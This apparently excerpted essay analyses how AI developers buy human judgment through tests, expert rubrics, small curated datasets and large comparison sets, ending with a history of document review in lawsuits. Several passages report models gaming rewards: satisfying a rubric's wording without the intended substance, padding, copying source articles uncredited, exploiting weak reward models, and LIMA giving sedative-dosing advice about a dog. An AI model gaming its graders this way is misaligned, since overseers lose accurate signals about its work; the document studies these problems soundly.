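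A program's mistakes are easier to repair than a reward model's. A developer who finds that agents read the project history can delete that history. Developers can't simply delete a reward model's bias towards confident answers, and retraining the model may introduce another bias.

### How far better tests can go

Much of the gap between tests and human judgment arises because programmers wrote the tests for another purpose. They wrote SWE-bench Verified's tests to confirm one particular fix. Such tests can miss faults elsewhere. They can also be too strict, as OpenAI points out, and reject a correct solution that differs from the original. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed changes for 27 tasks on which a model had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only one. Strictness was therefore the smaller problem in that study.

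Developers can keep the tests hidden so that a model can't write code to fit them, as DeepSeek did for its contest problems. Epoch AI blocks network access during its evaluations and deletes each project's later history. A style checker can catch some of the quality problems that maintainers complained about, and running a project's full test suite can catch some of the damage to other code. OpenAI notes that flaws in tests are easier to find now than a short time ago.

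Developers can afford to spend more on each task. If a task is used 320 times, raising its price from $1,000 to $5,000 raises the cost of each judgment from about $3 to $16, still a fifteenth of the $245 that an expert judgment costs. A developer could also have experts audit a sample of the attempts that passed, as with an AI judge, and write new tests based on the experts' reasons for rejecting some of them.

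But someone has to think of each fault before a program can test for it. In METR's 2025 trial, one maintainer knew why an odd line of code had to stay but had never written the reason down, so no test would have covered it. Better tests will probably close much of the gap in functionality but less of the gap in quality, where people disagree about what good code looks like.

### Work that has no cheap check

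*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards suit easily checked mathematics and code, but not tasks whose results are hard to verify. Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. Developers can now include some proofs, because a program can check those written in a formal language. DeepSeek's science questions were all multiple choice, which makes them easy to score but unlike most scientific work.

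Sometimes a check exists but takes too long. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because running the evaluations slowed training, and R1 was not much better at software engineering than the company's previous model. Waiting is a much bigger problem when the result depends on the outside world. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to its quality.

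Other work has no single right result. Two programs can pass the same tests while one is much easier to extend, and two legal memos can cite the same cases but differ in how well they advise the client. A program can check that the citations exist and that the figures add up, but rewarding a model only for that doesn't train it to give better advice. DeepSeek calls scaling up reinforcement learning for such tasks an open problem. For R1, it had people help create examples for the model to imitate and kept the reinforcement learning short. Experts can also list what a good answer should contain and have a model grade answers against that list.

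## Having experts write grading criteria instead of grading outputs

An expert writes a list of grading criteria, or rubric, once for each task, and an AI judge checks every attempt against it, so the expert's hours no longer grow with the number of attempts. According to 科技迷M, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write such rubrics. Some workers write the rubrics, some grade rubrics written by others, and some use the rubrics to write an ideal answer.

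### From criteria to a score

Each criterion has a weight w, and the judge decides whether the output meets it (m = 1) or doesn't (m = 0). The score is

S = Σ wm / Σ w

In rubrics that also contain penalties, the sum below the line includes only the positive weights.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe course is to start with about 150. The table applies four of the paper's criteria, slightly simplified, to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the formula.

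| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the test results show severe acidosis | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Score | 16 | 7/16 = 44% | 9/16 = 56% |

Answer A could harm the patient but scores only about 12 percentage points lower than answer B. A 5-point penalty for recommending the full dose at once would cut answer A's score to 2/16, or about 13 percent. The expert therefore has to anticipate the dangerous mistake as well as list what a good answer contains.

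In training, these scores can replace the 1 or 0 from a program. Partial credit helps on hard tasks because a model can learn from the differences between attempts even when none is fully right. Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning steps in mathematics.

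### Can a model apply a physician's criteria?

The best-known rubric set is OpenAI's HealthBench, which tests AI answers in 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and guessing gets about 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707. The test covers only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. The same study also used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI summaries of health topics, and 85 percent of the criteria it applied were specific to one conversation. The test gives little evidence of how accurately the grader applies those criteria.

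A second physician would agree with the first somewhat more closely than the AI grader does. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found that on 52 of the original cases, AI graders scored about 0.67 when compared with physicians, while physicians scored 0.73 when compared with each other. A judge model built for the task may close this gap. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.76 when compared with two groups of physicians, and the benchmark's own judge model averaged 0.83.

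The wording of a criterion matters too. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, criticise the HealthBench criterion "briefly describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants" because a judge that doesn't know the causes will pass an answer that lists the wrong ones. Their own criteria include the expected content, such as a particular explanation of why small cities lose workers. Across ten reports, their AI judge agreed with people on 92 percent of criteria.

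Detailed criteria like these make the judge's work easier, but they can unfairly penalize a good report that reaches a different conclusion. This matters little for a drug dose but much more for a forecast or a business strategy, where experts disagree.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at the data vendor Scale AI trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. Other models wrote the criteria, using a reference answer to each question. During training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

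Training with the best rubric method gave relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA's science questions, compared with training on a judge's plain score from 1 to 10. In the best method, the judge read all the criteria and then gave a single overall score, instead of adding up weights as in the example above. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

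A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written criteria:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a plain score | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a score after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

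Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it criteria that a model had written without seeing one. Physicians' criteria scored about 3 points higher than either of these, and criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer scored about 4 points higher than either. An expert's answer may therefore be about as useful as an expert's rubric if a model uses the answer to write criteria, at least for short medical questions.

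One weakness is that GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the final HealthBench test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what this judge scores highly. GPQA's questions are multiple choice, so the gain there can't have come from this, but it was also much smaller.

### How many attempts pay for a rubric

Writing a rubric can take far longer than grading one output. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of work for 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second worked with the first until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, and reviewers sent back 41 percent of their criteria for improvement.

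Li and colleagues needed far less time because a model extracted the criteria from published expert articles. Experts then spent over 400 hours reviewing and refining 9,430 criteria, or about two and a half minutes each.

If a rubric costs W to write, an expert charges g to grade one attempt and an AI judge charges j, the rubric is cheaper once the number of attempts exceeds

n = W / (g − j)

Li and colleagues' judge cost about 25 cents per report, so j hardly affects the result, and the calculation can use expert hours instead of dollars. The table assumes that an expert takes 109 minutes to grade an attempt, as in GDPval.

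| Rubric set | Expert hours per task | Attempts before the rubric is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench II (review only) | 3 | 2 |
| ProfBench | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| ResearchRubrics | 28 | 16 |

ProfBench's hours include thinking up the task and grading three answers, so its true break-even point is lower. The assumed grading time affects the break-even point more. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing, grading one student's research proposal took one to two hours. At that rate, ResearchRubrics would break even after 14 to 28 attempts. At two minutes, the time lawyers typically spent on a comparison in Yang and colleagues' experiment, it would take more than 800.

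A developer can pass most of these break-even points in one training run. Even a rubric that takes 28 hours of human time works out to about 21 minutes per attempt if it is used for 80 attempts, which is 16 in each of five runs, as in the earlier estimate for automatic checks.

Rubrics written for a test, by contrast, save money only if other people reuse them. Sharma and colleagues graded 303 reports from three systems. At 109 minutes per report, experts could have graded them all in 550 hours, a fifth of the time it took to build the benchmark. Other people have since reused its rubrics.

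In training, the bigger cost comes from the number of different tasks that need rubrics. *LexRubric* (2026) paid three legal experts for each of 872 tasks, about $154,000 in all or $177 per task. At that price, rubrics for 20,000 questions would cost $3.5 million. At 28 hours per question and $134 an hour, the earlier estimate for an expert hired through a vendor, they would cost about $75 million. Cost is a likely reason Gunjal and colleagues had models write their rubrics.

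Experts can also reuse the same criteria across tasks. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts developed 101 criteria that an AI judge applies to every report across 50 tasks. They still had to write guidance for each task on what an adequate report should contain, because a general list can't include the task-specific facts the judge needs.

### Good scores for bad work

A rubric covers only what its writer thought of and could put into words. An expert who reads a whole report may notice that two sections make incompatible assumptions, or that the most important point is on the last page, but the report loses no points for these faults unless a criterion covers them. Experts can add criteria for coherence and emphasis, but these are vaguer than a check for a particular fact, so they are harder for a judge to apply.

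Many rubrics for research reports mostly test whether the report includes the right material. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that its completeness score doesn't measure whether the facts or reasoning are correct. The paper assesses arguments separately, but its two AI judges agreed too little on general flaws in reasoning for those results to count towards the score.

A model can also meet the wording of a criterion without doing what the expert wanted. In the bicarbonate example, a lenient judge might give full marks to an answer that lists several possible doses, including 150, and leaves the choice to the reader. Longer reports have more chances to match criteria, and in ResearchRubrics length had a modest positive correlation with the score for two of the three systems (about 0.24 to 0.28). Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the correlation came from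 useful content and how much from a bias towards length.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested padding directly and found no detectable increase in scores, whereas deleting an analysis lowered the score for that part. This suggests that plain filler doesn't raise scores. But training reinforces whatever earns points, which may be much subtler than the padding a researcher would add.

Criteria that penalise errors are the obvious defence, and ResearchRubrics gives serious errors weights as low as −5. Such criteria are hard to write in advance. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2 percent, with and without model-written criteria about likely mistakes. They suggest that anticipating a model's mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

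Rubrics based on published articles have another loophole, because an agent with web access may find the article. Li and colleagues told the systems not to open the source articles and gave no credit for material that a report cited from them. An agent that copied the material without citing it would probably still get credit.

### When every output passes

A criterion becomes useless for training once every attempt meets it, because it then adds the same amount to every score in the group.

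Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, found that scores approached this ceiling. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, and the researchers used these rubrics to test seven versions of a system that writes notes from recordings of medical visits. The median score stayed near 84 percent for four versions, then rose to about 95 percent when the system switched to newer models. At least a quarter of the scores were then 100 percent, though a clinician might still have preferred some of those notes to others.

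Systems have more room to improve on research reports. The best system in Li and colleagues' original test met 45 percent of the criteria. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) lists 51 percent for the team's own system, and the top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard is now 56 percent. On ResearchRubrics, the best score rose from 68 percent in the original paper to LongCat's 80 percent. Some of these gains may be due to the use of different judges.

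*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, deals with the problem by tightening tasks that prove too easy. That takes more expert time, so W is not really a one-time cost. If a rubric needs a substantial rewrite for each new generation of models, each rewrite has to save enough expert grading time to justify the time spent on it.

Models can rewrite criteria more cheaply than experts can, but doing so throughout training is still expensive. In *RubiCap* (2026), writing rubrics for 50,000 images cost $111, plus $517 for the model-written captions they were based on. *RubiCap* wrote the rubrics only once because updating them to match the model's current behaviour would have cost far more and slowed every training step.

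### Criteria written by models

Most of the criteria in models' first drafts aren't worth keeping. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models write 14,450 criteria from AI-written reports on 104 questions about finance. They had three AI judges apply each criterion to ten reports and kept it only if the judges agreed on all ten. That left 3,687. Of these, 1,056 were useless for comparing the systems because every report met them, and another 31 because none did. Removing them left 2,600 criteria, 18 percent of the original number.

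To test the model judges, Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts with about ten years' experience apply a sample of the criteria. On average, a model and an analyst agreed 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for two analysts. When the three models were unanimous and the three analysts were too, the two groups gave the same verdict in 98.7 percent of cases, but these are presumably the easy ones.

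This is good evidence that models can apply the criteria, but it isn't evidence that an analyst would have chosen the same ones. The selection rule favours criteria that are easy to apply consistently and may remove some that test an analyst's insight. It can also keep a criterion that all three models misread in the same way.

Criteria based on expert reports have a better foundation, but a single report may not be enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues sorted 3,079 Chinese financial reports into 99 types and had models extract the recurring questions for each type. The typical report covered only about half the questions for its type. Grading AI reports only on the questions in one source report raised their scores by 10.5 points and changed the ranking of the systems. DeepResearch Bench II, which takes each task's criteria from a single article, may have the same problem.

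The first author, a finance graduate student, checked 300 of the AI judges' decisions on these criteria and agreed with 74 percent of one judge's and 72 percent of the other's. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.71 between the two judges, but only 0.49 and 0.43 between each judge and the student. The judges may share mistakes, though with only one human checker it is hard to know whether they or the student were wrong.

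Human comparisons can also train the model that writes the criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), research agents trained on such a model's criteria scored higher than agents trained on criteria from GPT-5 or on one general list written by people. The study did not compare the model's criteria with ones experts wrote for each question, which would have been a harder test.

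Shah and colleagues had two clinicians and OpenAI's o3 write separate rubrics for each case, then compared how the rubrics ranked ten notes. For early versions of the system, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with the model's. For later versions, the rank correlation was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and the model's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between the two clinicians'. Part of this change came from scores bunching near 100 percent, which makes rankings less reliable. The model's rubrics cost about a thousandth as much as the clinicians'.

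If ties are ignored, a correlation of 0.38 to 0.43 means that two clinicians' rubrics rank a pair of notes in the same order about 70 percent of the time. GDPval's experts agreed 71 percent of the time when they compared outputs directly. The AI judge gave nearly identical scores each time it applied the same rubric, so most of the disagreement must come from what the clinicians chose to include and how they weighted it. A developer who buys one rubric per task gets consistent scores, but every score for that task reflects the same expert's opinion.

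Having a model polish experts' criteria can make AI judges agree less with people. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase the criteria, the judges' agreement with human judgments, measured by macro-F1, fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Adding a few short examples to each criterion instead raised macro-F1 by 1 to 3 points.

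## Whether small curated datasets are enough

A rubric spreads one expert's work over many attempts. The price of each judgment would matter even less if a model needed only a few. At $245 each, the price in the earlier expert example, a thousand judgments cost $245,000, which a large developer could easily afford, while a million cost $245 million. Developers have published successful training sets of both sizes.

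### The claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches style

The case for small datasets rests on what *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and that later training teaches it which of the many styles it has seen to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

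To test this, Zhou and colleagues took LLaMA 65B, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, and trained it to imitate 1,000 answers. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used no comparisons between answers and no reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43 percent of the time against GPT-4, 46 percent against Claude and 65 percent against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA handled conversations badly at first, but adding 30 example conversations to its training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45 to 76 percent. In a separate test of a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers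 improved the results, but sixteen times as many answers from the same website did not.

LIMA's results are impressive for 1,000 examples, though crowdworkers still preferred GPT-4 outright 57 percent of the time. The win over DaVinci003 doesn't show that human feedback was useless, because the two models had different pretraining. Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether training on comparisons as well would have improved LIMA. In their test of whether more examples help, ChatGPT graded the responses on a scale from 1 to 6, which could easily hide a modest gain.

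### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Style is an easy case because a model's training data already contains many polite, well-organised answers. Two studies from early 2025 made the same argument about difficult mathematics. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it to imitate long worked solutions.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and removed those that either of two Qwen models could solve. They picked 1,000 of the rest, across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long solutions. Google's Gemini wrote the solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also used budget forcing, in which the program adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop reasoning, to make it continue.

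*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that even strong models usually got wrong. Some solutions came from people and others from models, including DeepSeek-R1.

| Training set | Score on AIME 2024 before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| s1, 1,000 examples | 26.7% | 50.0% (56.7% with budget forcing) |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 16.5% | 57.1% |

More data of the same kind added little in s1. Training on all 59,000 questions gave 53.3 percent, one more correct answer out of 30 than training on 1,000. But a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6 percent. Some of that lead may come from better solutions, since DeepSeek's R1 wrote them, but Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could do as well.

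LIMO has the better evidence that the ability came from pretraining. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size whose pretraining included less high-quality mathematical data, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0 percent. Developers may therefore need fewer examples as pretraining improves, which would reduce what they pay experts.

In s1, only 53.6 percent of the Gemini solutions were correct. A model that improves by imitating such solutions is probably learning to reason at length and check its work rather than learning new mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from s1 that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model.

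### One problem and two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model, on a single problem with a known answer. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same result.

"One example" is a little misleading, because training used one human answer but up to about two million automatic judgments. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in each training step, for up to about 2,000 steps, and a program scored each attempt. One example would be of little use for training a model to write legal memos, which no program can score. The researchers also first trained the model on all 1,209 problems to identify promising ones, though most of the other problems they tried individually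 gave large gains too.

Much of the gain came from better formatting rather than better mathematics, because the untrained model often failed to put its answer where the grading program looked for it. When the researchers rewarded the model only for the format of its answer, its score reached about 65 percent. Training on a single problem did no better in several cases. Rewarding the model for matching a wrong answer, 4, still raised its score to 57 percent.

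The method also did much less for a model from another company. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained an average of 1.5 points across six tests after training on one problem, and 2.3 points after training on all 1,209.

### Corrections to the scores

Qwen's pretraining data may include some of the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady improvement, and random rewards gave none. The one-example study tested a smaller Qwen model on MATH500, so part of its gain may be recall.

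The problem could affect s1 and LIMO too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems word for word, but none from AIME 2025. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did not test the 32B model that s1 and LIMO used. LIMO also improved from 27.3 to 75.4 percent on newer material, a 2024 Chinese school competition, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain all of its gain.

Scores on small tests are also noisy. On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 points, and the s1 and LIMO studies report starting scores 10 points apart for the same model on the same 30 problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models repeatedly with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small tests. They also found that many reported gains from reinforcement learning shrank when they repeated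 the tests, while gains from imitating worked solutions held up better. This favours the s1 and LIMO results over the one-example result.

It is less clear whether the careful selection mattered. In s1, training on 1,000 randomly chosen questions gave a score of 36.7 percent, compared with 50.0 for the selected set, a difference of four problems. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that it made little difference whether the training problems were similar to the test. Its fine-tuned models could solve about as many AIME problems as R1 with four times as many attempts, so their main weakness was inconsistency. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared the LIMO set with a lower-quality one and found that LIMO's advantage was smaller in the more capable of two models. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat proved that a small selected set can beat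 the full one, but only under certain conditions on the size and quality of the data.

Standard tests can also miss what a small dataset leaves out. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models can recover after their reasoning has been led astray. LIMO's model was the worst at this, despite decent scores when it worked alone. In further experiments, training on less data did not always make recovery worse, but it did make recovery vary widely from one saved version of a model to the next. An agent that works for hours will eventually make a mistake, so this weakness matters more in long tasks than in competition problems.

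### Who had already done the judging

A small dataset can contain a lot of other people's work. Most of LIMO's problems needed no new human solution because strong models could supply one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that for a later version, three models, including R1, wrote solutions to 2,125 problems, and the researchers kept the 800 best. Google hasn't published how much human feedback went into the Gemini model used to build s1.

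This kind of copying, called distillation, saves money for later developers, but it doesn't help the developer of the strongest model, who has no better model to copy. It also means that s1 and LIMO provide little evidence about human judgments, since programs with answer keys did most of the judging for R1.

LIMA also used judgments that nobody paid for, although it didn't copy from another model. Each of its 400 Stack Exchange answers had a score of at least 10, so readers had cast at least 4,000 votes on them. No website collects readers' votes on due diligence reports or hospital discharge plans, which are mostly confidential.

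LIMA's examples are also answers to imitate rather than judgments, and writing an answer takes longer than judging one. At GDPval's average times, a demonstration costs about 3.7 times as much as a $245 judgment, or about $910. A thousand would cost $910,000, which is still affordable. A bigger problem is that imitation works best when the expert's work is better than the model's. Once a model usually matches or beats professionals, as one apparently did on GDPval by late 2025, copying the average professional could make it worse. Experts can still say which of its outputs is better, but that requires collecting comparisons instead of demonstrations.

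### Why Meta collected a million comparisons

Two months after LIMA, Meta took the opposite approach with its chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million human comparisons, which Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. At $1 each, they would have cost about $1 million.

Meta collected its comparisons in batches because the model kept changing. People compared answers from the newer versions during the project, so the comparisons didn't go out of date the way the Pong agent's did. As the model improved, raters also reported far more pairs with little or no difference between the answers. A close call usually carries less information than a clear one, so a developer needs more comparisons to learn the same amount. A fixed set of a thousand examples can't keep up with a changing model, though a developer could buy a new thousand for each version. At $245 per judgment, 14 such rounds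 would cost $3.4 million.

Large collections also cover rare failures better. If a model does something harmful in 1 conversation out of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one case, while a million would contain about 500. A developer can save effort by deliberately looking for such cases, as Zhou and colleagues did when they wrote 13 examples of how to refuse or partly refuse a bad request. LIMA then responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. It advised one user on dosing a neighbour's dog with a sedating drug. A failure like that would barely change crowdworkers' average preferences over 300 prompts.

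The third reason is that optimising harder against a reward model requires a better one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised answers against the small models and scored them with the large one. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, because the answers increasingly exploited the small models' mistakes. Training the small models on more comparisons helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much.

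### What another thousand judgments buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed such a rule. If M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far training may move the model from its starting point, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log(pM), K)

Here p reflects how well comparisons carry over from one request to another. It is 1 if every answer people have judged is relevant to every request, and 0.01 if only one in a hundred is.

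The two quantities limit each other. With few comparisons, a developer who trains harder only finds more of the reward model's mistakes. In the simplest method, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, K is about log N − 1, so choosing safely among ten times as many answers requires about ten times as many comparisons.

When K isn't the limit, the formula gives these gains relative to 1,000 comparisons:

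| Comparisons | Cost at $245 each | Relative gain, p = 1 | Relative gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $245,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | $2.45 million | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 100,000 | $24.5 million | 1.29 | 1.73 |
| 1,000,000 | $245 million | 1.41 | 2.00 |

Spending a thousand times as much would increase the gain by 41 to 100 percent. The last step, from 100,000 comparisons to a million, costs about $220 million and adds 10 to 15 percent. At $1 per comparison, the same step would cost $900,000, which a company like Meta would readily pay. Expert prices therefore change how many judgments are worth buying, as well as the total cost.

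Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the results, even when about a third of the labels were wrong. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well in some settings, but rules in which the gain grew in proportion to M or its square root fit much worse. The evidence for steeply falling returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

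Each prompt in the experiment came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Someone with money for 600 expert judgments would spread them over far more than two tasks, and would probably do better than the curve suggests. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of human raters, and selected among finished answers without training the model that wrote them. They list human preferences and actual training as future work.

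Better judgments may be worth more than additional ones. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. Notes on each task and guidelines for judging it improved the resulting reward model by 1.1 points. When annotators could also use search engines and strong AI models, the improvement was 3.2 points. Such checking takes time, so it probably also raises the price of each judgment.

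### Long expert work

A thousand examples of good style don't teach a specialised skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained one model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific models did far better at mathematics and multi-step questions, so a developer might need a separate set for each kind of work. A thousand judgments for each of GDPval's 44 occupations would cost about $10.8 million, still far less than $245 million.

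The closest test on long tasks is *LIMI* (2025), which trained an agent on 78 examples. That agent scored 73.5 percent on the AgencyBench benchmark, while a similar agent trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8 percent. But a third agent, trained on a different set of 260 examples, scored only 39.2 percent, so the content of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number. These results don't show whether 10,000 examples as suitable as the 78 would have produced a better agent.

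*LIMR* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison, though on mathematics. Reinforcement learning on 1,389 problems selected from a pool of 8,523 matched or beat training on the whole pool. The selection relied on how the model's rewards changed during training. If those rewards came from expert judgments, a developer would have to pay for many of them before knowing which tasks to keep.

Success is also easy to measure in mathematics. An AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999 that can be checked against a key. If a model had learned only the style of expert work, its 40-page report might still mislead a hurried rater, as assertive answers did in Hosking and colleagues' study. Small datasets look best on short answers judged by preference and on problems with an answer key, and neither kind of test would reveal this problem in long reports.

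Nobody seems to have published a study that varies the number of expert judgments on long professional work and measures the returns. Such a study would be expensive but feasible. A developer could train three models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 expert judgments, with each smaller set contained in the next, at a cost of $2.45 million. Having experts grade all three on GDPval would add about $1.5 million, at the earlier estimate of $485,000 per model.

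## How software replaced part of human document review in lawsuits

A large lawsuit may involve millions of documents, so lawyers have long had to ask how few of them experts need to judge. Lawyers were training software on their own decisions about documents years before AI developers trained chatbots on people's comparisons of responses.

### Why reading became the main expense

In the discovery stage of an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, such as every document about a certain kind of transaction. The side that receives the request collects its employees' emails and files, picks out those that answer the request (the "responsive" ones), and hands them over, except for privileged material such as confidential legal advice. Traditionally, lawyers read every document collected.

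For RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Pace and Zakaras studied 57 cases at eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for about 73 percent of the cost of producing electronic documents, processing for 19 percent, and collection for 8 percent. The companies chose which cases to share, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Pace and Zakaras saw little room to make human review cheaper. The highest speed anyone claimed was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader reads about 600 words in that time and takes in half of them. Companies were already using temporary lawyers, whose rates had probably fallen as low as they would go. Sending the work to India or the Philippines was cheaper still but made it harder to supervise reviewers and protect confidential material.

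*Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey widens the gap* (Robinson, 2026) reports that 49 percent of respondents put the price of on-site attorney review above $40 an hour. At $40 an hour, an attorney who reads 50 to 100 documents an hour costs about 40 to 80 cents per document, so reading a million documents once costs about $400,000 to $800,000. Wages and reading time were both near their lower limits, so the only way left to save money was to have people read fewer documents.

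### What human reviewers miss

Two measures describe how well a review went:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

precision = relevant documents found / all documents selected

Suppose a collection contains 10,000 relevant documents, and a review selects 8,000 documents, of which 6,000 are relevant. Its recall is 60 percent (6,000 of 10,000) and its precision is 75 percent (6,000 of 8,000). A reader can measure precision from the selected documents alone, but recall also depends on how many relevant documents the review missed.

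*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) showed that lawyers can badly overestimate the share of relevant documents their searches find. Two lawyers were defending a company in a case with about 40,000 documents. They wrote requests for information, and paralegals ran keyword searches until the lawyers were satisfied that they had more than 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then had the lawyers judge random samples of documents the searches had not retrieved, mixed with others so that the lawyers couldn't tell which were which. On average across 40 requests, 79 percent of the retrieved documents were relevant (precision), but the searches found only 20 percent of the relevant documents (recall). The recall figure is an upper limit, because Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the collection where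 they expected to find relevant documents.

The searches failed because people can't predict all the words others will use for a subject. The test covered only keyword searching, so it doesn't show how much lawyers miss when they read every document.

Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) came closer to testing that. They had two new teams of professional reviewers each judge the same random sample of 5,000 documents, drawn from those that lawyers had reviewed for the US Department of Justice during the merger of Verizon and MCI. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated the overlap between the reviews, which is the number of documents marked relevant in both reviews divided by the number marked relevant in at least one. The overlap was 28 percent between the new teams, and 16 percent between each new team and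 the original review.

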